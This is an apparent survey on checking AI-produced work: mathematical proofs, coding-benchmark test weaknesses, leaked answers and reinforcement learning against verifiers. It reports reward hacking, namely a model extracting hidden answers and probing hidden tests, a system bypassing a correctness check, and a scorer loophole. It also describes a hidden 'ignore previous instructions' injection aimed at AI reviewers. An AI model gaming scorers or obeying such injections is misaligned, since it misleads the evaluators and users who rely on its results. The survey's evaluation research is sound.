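The 2025 olympiad results weakened the claim that AI systems need a proof checker to do well at the competition. In *OpenAI IMO Gold Medal* (Asher, 2025), a discussion among users of the proof checker Lean, Jason Rute recalled that a year earlier Lean had been the only way to do well. A skeptic could still suspect that a checker had helped in training. Google DeepMind described its approach as based "purely on natural language", but one participant in the discussion wondered whether the company had used Lean to train a model that judges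 prose proofs.

Another participant, Alex Meiburg, explained why prose from a model is harder to trust than prose from a mathematician. When a mathematician skips a step, Meiburg assumes she has the details in her head, but a language model may write "by a standard result" to justify a false step.

### Ten research problems in a week

Olympiad graders already know how to solve the problems, but research problems usually have no answer key. First Proof, a test from February 2026, was an exception. Anthropic (2026) describes it as ten research-level problems whose solutions were known to the mathematicians who set them. The mathematicians kept the solutions encrypted while companies and amateurs tried the problems.

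OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems, posted its attempts on February 14, and at first claimed six successes. Less than a week later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reported that five had "a high chance of being correct" and several others were still under review. OpenAI had given up on its proof of problem 2 after reading the official commentary and other people's analysis. The count of five is OpenAI's own estimate, based on feedback from experts.

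Others besides OpenAI were too confident. Scientific American reports that experts began to question some credible-looking solutions almost as soon as the organizers decrypted the answers. According to the magazine, proper vetting would take days, and judging whether a proof is original is even harder than judging whether it is correct.

The five successes also don't show what the model can do in a single attempt. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that it retry a strategy that had looked promising, and they asked it to expand parts of a proof after experts had commented. They also passed work between the model and ChatGPT for verification and style. For some problems, they chose the best of a few attempts themselves. The model was also still in training, and it solved problems 9 and 10 first and, by OpenAI's estimate, at least three more as training continued.

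OpenAI called this a fast sprint and said it was not a properly controlled evaluation. The First Proof team planned a second round with tighter controls. Jiang and colleagues note that this round grades correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so a valid proof may still score poorly if nobody can follow it.

### When an open problem already has a solution

In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that "open" on the site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search, finding all ten solutions in existing papers that he had missed (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*).

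Researchers who later ran Google's Gemini on 700 Erdős conjectures listed as open faced the same difficulty. Jiang and colleagues point out that work on these problems has to distinguish contributions found in existing literature from other kinds of progress. For a result to count as new mathematics, the proof must be valid, it must answer the intended question, and it must not have been published before. A careful reader can judge validity from the proof alone, but judging whether it answers the right question requires knowing what Erdős intended, and checking that it is new requires a search that can never be quite complete. A count of "solved" problems can therefore shrink at each stage, even if the proofs contain no mistakes.

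### The 722 manuscripts of October 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released far more mathematics than experts could read. It had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems in an internal evaluation and published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The claimed results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how hard some problems are to solve approximately.

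OpenAI sorted the papers into families. A family can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Most results came from one fixed procedure and took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. Exceptions included a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, whose write-up people edited for readability.

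| October release | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems posed | about 4,000 |
| Manuscripts published | 722 |
| Families of results | 372 |
| Main results with a Lean proof | about 42% |
| Manuscripts withdrawn on October 7 | 3 |
| Other manuscripts revised | 14 |

The model's success rate is not simply 372 divided by 4,000, or about 9%, because one family may answer several problems, OpenAI left out results it considered minor, and some of the published proofs may be wrong.

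The three withdrawals came from a single sign error, which invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports. One error could affect all three because the papers were not independent samples. The 14 revisions ranged from repaired proofs and corrected statements to one outdated citation.

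OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the error, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but a later article by Infobae credits outside experts. After one day, 2.4% of the papers in the release had been corrected or withdrawn. That figure is weak evidence of the final error rate, because nobody could have read more than a small part of the collection in a day.

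OpenAI had warned that some unformalized results could contain errors and described the manuscripts as raw research data. It had also consulted an independent panel, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*, the group stressed that its involvement did not validate the results and called publication a first step.

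### How the unformalized papers have fared

Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London who works with Lean, looked at thirty of the manuscripts in his field. Infobae reports that he found seven relevant and only one formally verified. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the collection to be correct or repairable, but expects some proofs without Lean versions to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

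The writing was the first obstacle for several readers. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) describes a senior colleague of its author who tried to read the paper on one of his favorite problems and found it unintelligible. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, was more positive about the citations in the papers he saw.

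In late October, 719 manuscripts remained, according to Bañuelos (2026), *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)*. Fewer than half had a main result verified in Lean, and nobody yet knew which of the others were right. The mathematicians Infobae quotes think understanding all the material could take months or years.

One case in Bañuelos's article shows the work involved. GPT-6 Astra found a first proof of a conjecture on September 27. Constantin Kogler, a young researcher at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, spent ten days with a colleague understanding and rewriting the proof. He then learned that OpenAI had published a proof of the same conjecture, and four hours later he posted his own paper, which he says is much better.

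If each family has one main result, about 216 main results have no Lean proof. Checking them at Kogler's pace, with two people spending ten days on each, would take about 4,300 person-days, or nearly twenty years for one mathematician. This estimate is rough, because Kogler was rewriting his proof as well as checking it, and some papers will be easier than others. Even so, the model produces results much faster than people can check them. OpenAI says it needed the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result.

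An unchecked proof hampers research even if it turns out to be wrong. Bañuelos points out that a young researcher working on one of these problems can't tell whether the problem has been solved or is still open. Tao compares the situation to having a film spoiled, because mathematicians who know that a solution exists can't explore the problem as richly as before.

Experts willing to check proofs may also become harder to find. The Association for Human Mathematics asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI after the release, and those who agree may not want to check its proofs. Mathematicians also traditionally reward whoever publishes a result first, so a person who spends weeks confirming a machine's proof may get little credit.

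### The proof that only a committee can read

On October 26, OpenAI announced three more results and, this time, asked outside scientists to coordinate the review of two of them, according to Inc. Russia. For one result, OpenAI said that its model had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which puts a lower limit on the time any algorithm needs for certain logic problems. Three specialists took charge of the review, including Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who had helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999. At their request, OpenAI published the proof and a Lean version. The reviewers also wrote an open letter asking how the field should credit people who check and explain machine-made results.

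The second result is a theorem about waves that implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. Advisers recommended that OpenAI publish the model's text as it stood so that other mathematicians could study it for themselves.

The third result concerns Yang–Mills theory, the framework behind physicists' account of elementary particles. One of the Millennium Prize problems asks for a proof that the theory exists as consistent mathematics and that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. OpenAI says its model has proved the existence part, but has not released the 1,147-page proof. According to Hindustan Times, a committee of five physicists will decide what to do with the proof, but first wants to be convinced that it is correct.

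Having a small committee check a proof privately before publishing it spares other mathematicians from spending months on an argument that may be wrong, but five readers can miss a gap that five hundred might notice. Until the committee publishes the proof, nobody outside it can confirm or refute the result, and the claim is not yet evidence of what the model can do.

### Using a model as the grader

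A company with thousands of proofs and few experts can ask another model to read them first. The benefit depends on how many wrong proofs the model passes. Suppose ten proofs in a hundred are correct and the model passes all ten. If it also passes half of the wrong ones, an expert has to read 55 proofs to find the ten correct ones. If it passes only 5% of the wrong ones, she has to read 14 or 15.

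Even a figure as pessimistic as half has some support, since the judges in Iyengar's tests accepted 50.7% of wrong answers to competition problems on a single call. Those tests date from 2026 and used problems with short final answers, so the rate can't be applied to research proofs or to the newest models. A long proof gives a judge more chances both to find an error and to overlook one.

A checker can also reject a valid proof. When asked about the October release for the Information Age article, GPT-5.6 Sol called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination" that nobody should cite without a complete expert audit. Only an expert or a Lean check can determine whether that warning was correct or the proof was valid. A rejected result may be lost for good if nobody looks at it again.

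A prose grader is also vulnerable to instructions in the text it reads. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a biomechanics paper with a sentence hidden in a figure, in tiny letters that matched the color of the graph, telling any AI reviewer to ignore its previous instructions and write a good review. The publisher has retracted the paper. No similar instructions have been found in the October manuscripts. Such instructions can't sway a proof checker such as Lean, because it doesn't form an opinion of the proof. Jiang and colleagues therefore give a model's critique less weight as evidence than a proof assistant's check, even when the critique sounds sensible.

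Models can save experts more time by translating prose proofs into Lean. For the Navier–Stokes result, OpenAI reported that finding the proof took about 88 hours and that formalizing and verifying it took 17 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Experts still need to review the formal statement. If they want to rely on lemmas in the prose proof, they also need to review the prose, since it may differ from the formal version, as it did for the Navier–Stokes result.

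This is also why Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. Experts could then have started with the results least likely to waste their time. OpenAI says it will keep adding formal versions of the other manuscripts.

### Why the failures matter

Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. "That is how open science works," he said, according to Infobae. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) had made a similar complaint about OpenAI's ten results in August.

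In October OpenAI did give the total, along with estimates of the computing used and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families of results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that it did not publish the prompts or the computing time for each problem. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Sutherland says people should treat this as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results.

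A list of failures would show which kinds of problem are hard for the model, and could help settle where the problems came from. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions were too specialized for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of, and they suspect the model came up with them. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this. If the model did choose some of its own problems, it may have favored ones it could solve, and its record would be weaker evidence of how it would do on problems chosen by others.

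OpenAI's defenders can reply that a correct proof is still correct even if the model failed on 3,000 other problems. This is a good answer for the 42% of main results with Lean proofs, provided that the formal statements are right, because anyone can run a strict check on the published files. The release is therefore strong evidence that the model can prove at least some new theorems.

The reply is weaker for the other 58%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model solves 300 of 4,000 problems and writes a plausible but wrong proof for each of the rest. If the checks before publication miss 3% of the wrong proofs, 111 will be published alongside the 300 correct ones, making 27% of the published proofs wrong. If the model had failed on only 100 problems, the same checks would have missed about three. A reader who has only the prose proofs therefore needs to know how often the model failed,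 and how often it detected the failure instead of submitting a bad proof.

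## Weak tests and leaked answers

Prose proofs have to wait for readers, who are in short supply, but a computer can test thousands of programs in minutes. However, the scores depend on the tests, and a model can also score well because it had access to the answers or exploited a flaw in the scorer.

### Why more samples make a weak test worse

Suppose each sample has a probability q of being wrong and passing the tests anyway. The chance that at least one of k independent samples does so is

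1 − (1 − q)^k

This is the pass@k formula with q in place of p, so repeated sampling finds gaps in the tests the same way it finds correct answers.

In a hypothetical benchmark of 100 problems, a model always solves 40 and can never solve the other 60. On each of those 60, 1% of its incorrect programs pass because the tests are too short. With one sample per problem, it scores 40.6 on average. With 100 samples, it has a 63% chance of a false success on each of the 60 problems, so its average score rises to about 78, although it still solves only 40. Weak tests make the published score wrong, whereas the ceiling described earlier limits how often a user receives a correct program.

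Researchers in automated program repair ran into this problem long before they used language models. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies of how people test and judge such repairs. One study found that wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude for two early repair tools. The tools found fewer correct repairs when they searched more widely but still accepted an early passing patch. Another study collected 1,988 passing patches from a later tool and labeled only 83 correct.

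Revising a program until it passes has a similar effect. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which models wrote patches for 449 tasks and then revised them using tests that another system had generated. The researchers kept the benchmark's own tests hidden.

| Model | Stage | Passed the generated tests | Of these, failed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Before revision | 229 | 50 (22%) |
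| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | After revision | 251 | 64 (25%) |
| GPT-4o | Before revision | 176 | 58 (33%) |
| GPT-4o | After revision | 198 | 71 (36%) |

Revision added 22 accepted patches for each model, but 14 of Claude's and 13 of GPT-4o's were wrong, so more than half of the apparent gain was false. Revision still helped a little, adding eight correct patches for Claude and nine for GPT-4o.

### Short test lists in early benchmarks

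Li and colleagues measured how many of AlphaCode's accepted programs were wrong, using three collections of problems that included the older APPS and their own CodeContests. From each collection, they picked 50 problems that a smaller version of the model had apparently solved and read one accepted program for each.

| Collection | Tests per problem | Samples per problem | Accepted programs that were wrong |
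|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21 | 10,000 | 60% |
| HumanEval | 8 | 200 | 30% |
| CodeContests, original tests | 12 | 1,000,000 | 62% |
| CodeContests, final version | 204 | 1,000,000 | 4% |

To add tests, they made small changes to existing inputs, such as increasing a number or swapping two characters. They ran 30 correct solutions on each new input and kept it only if all 30 gave the same output. They also dropped evaluation problems that still had too few tests, so the new tests account for only part of the fall from 62% to 4%.

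The 4% is only two programs out of 50, so the true rate could be as high as about 14%. Another 42% of the accepted programs gave correct outputs but were too slow for the contest's limits. HumanEval's rate may be lower partly because fewer samples were drawn, which Li and colleagues note tends to reduce false positives.

EvalPlus (2023) produced HumanEval+ and MBPP+, the longer test lists mentioned earlier. It generated inputs with a language model and random changes, removed those that broke written conditions, and ran a reference program to get the expected outputs. According to *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), EvalPlus added about 80 times as many tests. The new tests exposed faulty programs that the original tests had accepted.

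### Accepted patches that were wrong

SWE-bench gives a model the description of an issue that developers have already resolved, along with the project's code from before the fix. The model's patch must pass tests that failed before the fix and tests that passed both before and after it. Developers wrote the first kind to check one particular fix, so these tests may miss mistakes that those developers didn't make. SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard measure of AI programming, consists of 500 tasks that engineers selected after reviewing 1,699.

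*SWE-Bench+* (2024) reports a manual check of 251 accepted patches that a GPT-4 system had written for the original SWE-bench. The reviewers judged 12.75% of them incorrect and another 14.74% incomplete, and said weak tests had failed to catch these faults.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) covers 877 accepted patches from three systems on SWE-bench Verified. The researchers ran all of the developers' tests, instead of only those the benchmark uses, and found that 68 patches were wrong. They then generated inputs on which a patch and the developers' own fix might behave differently. These inputs flagged 260 patches, most of which had passed all the developers' tests.

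A difference in behavior isn't always an error. The researchers inspected 77 of the flagged patches and judged 22 incorrect and four correct. They were uncertain about the other 51, partly because some task descriptions were vague. The study therefore shows that some incorrect patches pass the tests, but the number could fall anywhere in a wide range.

*UTBoost* (2025) reports 169 wrong patches that had counted as successes on SWE-bench Verified and 176 on SWE-bench Lite, the smaller set used in "Large Language Monkeys". Some of these errors came from a faulty parser, the code that reads the test results, rather than from weak tests. Improving the parser and adding tests changed 24.4% of the rankings on Verified and 40.9% of those on Lite.

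Yu and colleagues searched for weak tests more thoroughly. They had a model write tests for the parts of the code that a fix affects. They then had it write patches that were wrong but still passed, and added tests to reject those patches. The new tests rejected 2,184 (about 20%) of 11,041 accepted patches from the 30 top-ranked systems on SWE-bench Verified. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and its rank from first to fifth.

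One example is a change to how Django, a popular web framework, passes a database password to another program. That program accepts only text, and 25 patches failed when the password was a number, a case the original tests hadn't tried. A critic could object that the task summary doesn't mention numeric passwords, and this objection applies to any test derived from the developers' fix.

Yu and colleagues inspected their new tests and found that, for 53 of the 500 tasks, some depended on details of the developers' fix and could have rejected other valid solutions. They corrected or removed these tests before reporting the 2,184 rejections. Excluding all 53 tasks would still leave 1,683 rejections, so those tasks don't explain the result. *UTBoost*'s tests rejected only 105 of the same patches, which shows how much an estimate of inflation depends on the effort put into finding errors.

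### What maintainers would accept

A patch can pass better tests and still not be useful to a project. METR (2026), a research organization that measures AI capabilities, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had adopted, and accepted only 68% of them. Using that figure as a baseline, METR estimated that maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that had passed the tests.

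Maintainers rejected some patches because they failed to solve the problem or broke other code, but rejected others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, so the finding doesn't mean that half of the patches gave wrong results. Unlike human contributors, the models also had no chance to respond to comments. METR expects better instructions could fix many of these faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current models may do better.

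### Tests that reject correct work

Bad tests can also make a system look weaker than it is. Brown and colleagues' work on repeated sampling found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had flaky tests, which can give different results for the same patch. Sometimes the developers' own fix failed these tests. Two tasks involved Python sets, which have no fixed order, so a patch that didn't sort its results passed only when they happened to come out in the expected order.

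Brown and colleagues also ran the CodeContests tests on solutions that the dataset lists as correct, and at least one failed on 35 of 122 problems. Some problems allow several correct outputs, but their tests accepted only one. Other tests used inputs that the problem description ruled out, such as zero where it required a positive number. Many of these invalid inputs came from the same small changes to inputs that had helped to reduce false positives, so those changes also caused some correct solutions to fail.

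Drawing more samples can get a correct answer past a flaky test, as with other false negatives, but it helps less when the test requires something the model has no reason to produce.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes such demands. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details of one particular solution. One task is to make a tool read type hints in Python code, but its tests load a function named get_annotation, which the description never mentions. A model that gives the function another name fails even if its code works. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features missing from the description. For example, one description mentions a single bug, but the tests come from a fix for three.

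The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 found difficult. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of all 500, and the 362 tasks outside that group may contain faults too. A model that fails every faulty task could score at most about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so faulty tasks made up most of the remaining room for improvement.

Maintainers in METR's study reviewed patches that had failed the tests on 27 tasks, and found a valid one on only one task. This can be consistent with OpenAI's finding, because a patch can fail an unfair test and also be wrong. METR asked whether a particular failed patch was good, while OpenAI asked whether a task's tests would reject good patches in general.

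OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents under human supervision marked 200 tasks as broken, while human engineers marked 249. Some tests rejected correct work, and others accepted incomplete fixes.

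The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 27.4% of the tasks were broken, which is the lower count, the best model must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 7.7% of the benchmark, because 80.3 and 27.4 add up to 107.7. The same review named weak tests as the main fault in only 4.1% of tasks, so the model must also have passed tasks whose main fault was something else. It may have guessed the missing requirements or already known them.

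### Answers the model has already seen

OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that the company considered almost impossible. One of these tasks requires a parameter named edit_only, which its description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1 and correctly guessed that the hidden tests would check for it.

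OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had the description, the tests and the developers' fix for each task, and tried different prompts over 15 turns. For the strongest cases, another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. Each model could reproduce the fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini reproduced both from a task's ID number.

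This proves that the models had seen some of the tasks, but does not show how much this raised their scores. The 31 suspicious tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, and GPT-5.2 may have solved some of them without using anything it had memorized. OpenAI says it found evidence that models do better on tasks they have seen, but gives no corrected score.

A model can also find the answer during the test. Its copy of the project may include later history that contains the fix, or the model may be able to search the web for discussion of the bug. This can help even a model whose training ended before the bug was fixed. Evaluators can prevent it by deleting the later history and cutting off internet access.

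Wu and colleagues stress that leaked answers and weak tests are separate problems. Even a new task can have poor tests, and excellent tests don't prevent a task's solution from being widely available online.

### Exploited scorers

A system that searches for a high score may find it easier to exploit the scorer than to do the task. This can happen by accident. An early repair experiment on the programming language PHP used the patched version of PHP to help run the tests that checked that same version.

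In February 2025, Sakana AI announced large speedups from CUDA kernels (programs for graphics chips) written by its AI system. After outsiders questioned the results, Sakana had to revise its claims and acknowledged that the system had bypassed the correctness check.

The loopholes that AlphaEvolve exploited were in code that scores mathematical constructions. Suppose a task asks for points at equal distances, and the scorer accepts distances that agree to ten decimal places. A program could then get full marks without solving the problem by placing the points so close together that every distance rounds to zero. Exact arithmetic closes this loophole.

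In June 2026, METR (2026) measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes half the time. The result changed by a factor of more than 20 depending on how METR treated cheating. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

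| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The first method is METR's standard one. It may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting the attempts as successes gives the model credit for work it did not do. Discarding them removes all the data for several long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors in software and research tasks.

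### Which remedies work

The best evidence is for larger hidden test suites. They helped cut the share of wrong programs accepted on CodeContests from 62% to 4%, and revealed errors in about a fifth of the accepted patches from the top SWE-bench systems. Strengthening a task cost Yu and colleagues about $5. But someone has to check the new tests, since some CodeContests inputs were malformed and 53 SWE-bench tasks were overly specific.

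Better tests correct a system's score more reliably than they improve the system. Wu and colleagues describe a check for crashes and memory errors that rejected 321 of 427 wrong patches from older repair tools. Adding the check to one of those tools produced only one more correct repair, because the check filters out wrong patches but doesn't generate new ones.

Evaluators can guard against leaked answers by testing a model only on problems published after its training data ends. LiveCodeBench makes this possible for contest problems by recording when each one appeared, and SWE-bench-Live applies the same idea to software projects. As with the olympiad problems, a lower score on newer problems may only mean that they are harder.

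SWE-bench Pro gives some evidence that the choice of material affects how much leaks. It uses projects whose licenses were meant to discourage companies from training on them. When OpenAI questioned models about its tasks, it found fewer and milder signs of leaked answers than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix. But its tests were no better. The stronger tests that Yu and colleagues wrote for 150 of its tasks lowered scores by an average of 16.5 percentage points, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified. They chose only tasks that at least one system had passed, so the drop on the full benchmark could differ.

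Reading accepted answers can reveal errors that nobody thought to test for, but the sample must be random to give an error rate for the whole benchmark. The 77 patches that researchers inspected in 2025 were already under suspicion, and OpenAI chose its 138 tasks because a model kept failing them, so neither error rate applies to all 500 tasks. Even if a reader finds no errors in 50 randomly chosen answers, the true error rate could still be about 6%.

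Reviewers also disagree with each other. In one study, five professional developers judged each of 189 patches, and all five agreed on only 62%. The maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had accepted. Reviewers therefore need an "uncertain" category, and having them also judge human patches helps show how strict they are.

### Results that hold up

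AlphaCode's ranking on Codeforces doesn't depend on the faulty tests that Li and colleagues found, because the website judged the programs with its own hidden tests. The contest results of 2026 are also fairly reliable, since the problems were new and the official tests were extensive. FunSearch's set of 512 points is reliable because anyone can check it directly. Theorems proved in Lean are reliable too, provided that the formal statement matches the intended theorem.

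Brown and colleagues reported 56% on SWE-bench Lite with 250 attempts per task, and got similar results after removing the tasks with flaky tests. But removing those tasks doesn't rule out wrong patches that pass every time, and with so many attempts, even a small gap in the tests could produce many false successes. The finding that coverage grows with more attempts is better supported than the 56% figure, because it also appeared on Lean problems, where false positives are very rare.

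The exact scores on SWE-bench Verified and the order of its top systems are unreliable, but much of the measured ability remains under the stronger tests, where the best system still solved 65.4% of the tasks. It may have recalled some of those solutions from memory, which better tests cannot detect.

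## Training against verifiers, and whether it carries over to tasks without them

A verifier that scores a model's attempts during training changes the model itself. If the training works, the deployed model gives right answers more often without anyone checking them. This matters for the skeptical argument because whatever the model has learned might also help on tasks that have no verifier.

### The training loop

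Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards repeats four steps.

1. The model writes several attempts, say eight, at each problem in a batch.
2. The verifier compares each final answer with an answer key, or runs each program on unit tests. An attempt earns 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
3. The training procedure compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same problem.
4. It adjusts the model so that attempts above the average become more likely and attempts below it less likely. The next round starts from the adjusted model.

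A common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), gives each attempt the weight

(reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight attempts pass, each success has a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If only one passes, its weight is about +2.6. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem in that round. The weight applies to the whole attempt, so a success makes the model more likely to repeat the reasoning as well as the answer.

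Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 20% of the time. Sixteen attempts would include a right answer 97% of the time, but a user without a verifier can't tell which one it is. If each stage of training doubles the odds of a right answer, the success rate rises from 20% to 33%, 50%, 67%, 80%, 89% and, after six stages, 94%. A single attempt is then almost as good as sixteen attempts with an oracle verifier were before, provided new problems need the same approaches that the training rewarded.

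Real training has a similar but less complete effect. The main study of its limits is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, by Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025). In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems for 150 steps. Its pass@1 on MATH500, a separate set of problems, rose from 34.5% to 74.4%. Before this training, the model already solved 96.2% of those MATH500 problems within 256 attempts.

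### Ability or reliability

Researchers disagree about whether such training gives a model new abilities or only makes its existing ones more reliable. Yue and colleagues argue that it mostly improves reliability. They compared models before and after training on mathematics (Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B), programming (two models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters) and questions about images (one model with 7 billion parameters). They sampled 128 attempts per problem on the larger mathematical benchmarks and 1,024 on two small contest sets.

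The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models (the same models before this training) overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at k = 128. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

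Training Qwen2.5-7B for longer raised pass@1 further but lowered coverage, both on the competition problems used for training and on 821 new ones from the same collection.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

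After step 150, pass@1 rose another 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on new ones, while coverage of the new problems fell by more than 4 points.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models. They also show that a base model assigns high probability to its trained version's solutions, but they tested this on only two problems. Distillation, which brings in new approaches by training a model to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning, raised coverage at every k they tested.

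### Lucky guesses and longer training

One reply is that the base models were guessing. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted a problem as solved only if some attempt had both the right answer and sound reasoning. An 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning in each attempt several times. By this measure, a trained version of Qwen2.5-32B stayed ahead of its base model on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 for every k up to 1,024. The 2025 contest took place after the base model's training data ended, so it could not have memorized the answers. On two easier sets the difference was small, and on Minerva the trained model showed no gain.

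Guessing probably explains some but not all of the base models' advantage on contests with whole-number answers. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to 25 easy word problems that the base model had solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and found valid reasoning for 24. Base models also overtook trained ones in programming, where a guess rarely passes every test. Wen and colleagues count incomplete reasoning as wrong, which could penalize a base model for skipping steps in a sound argument.

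Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding final answers can improve reasoning that the verifier never checks. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts reason soundly and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the flawed attempts reach it 30% of the time, so that 42% of all attempts pass. Under GRPO, sound attempts then have an average weight of about +0.97 and flawed ones about −0.24, so sound reasoning becomes more common. But flawed attempts that reach the right answer still get the reward. After 180 training steps, the model answered most of the easy training questions correctly, but many of the right answers still relied on flawed reasoning.

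Another reply is that the experiments stopped too early. Wen and colleagues cite *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), whose trained model had higher pass@k than its starting model for k up to 1,024. But more training steps are not enough on their own, as the table above shows. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), extending a run with the same settings caused a sharp drop in performance on programming problems. The researchers restored progress by resetting the reference model, which is an earlier copy of the model being trained. The training procedure discourages the model from drifting away from this copy.

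### Agents that use tools

The dispute began with problems that a model answers in one go. An agent can also search for information, and its later steps may depend on what it finds. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) introduced a measure for such agents called PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k independent runs succeeds when each run may use its tools at most T times. Raising k shows whether more attempts help, and raising T shows whether more tool use does.

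They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions that required searching a small set of paragraphs, then tested it on 100 problems of each of three types. The model had no tools for the mathematical problems. The comparison questions needed two separate searches. The bridge questions needed a second search that depended on the first, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. The table shows how many problems each model solved at least once in 64 runs, with up to five searches per run on the comparison and bridge questions.

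| Task | Base model | After imitating expert examples | After reinforcement learning | Gained and lost, reinforcement learning against base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 gained, 3 lost |
| Comparison questions | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 gained, 1 lost |
| Bridge questions | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 gained, 1 lost |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands what agents can do when one search depends on another. On the bridge questions, pass@1 fell from 36.3% to 33.5% while coverage rose, the reverse of what Yue and colleagues found.

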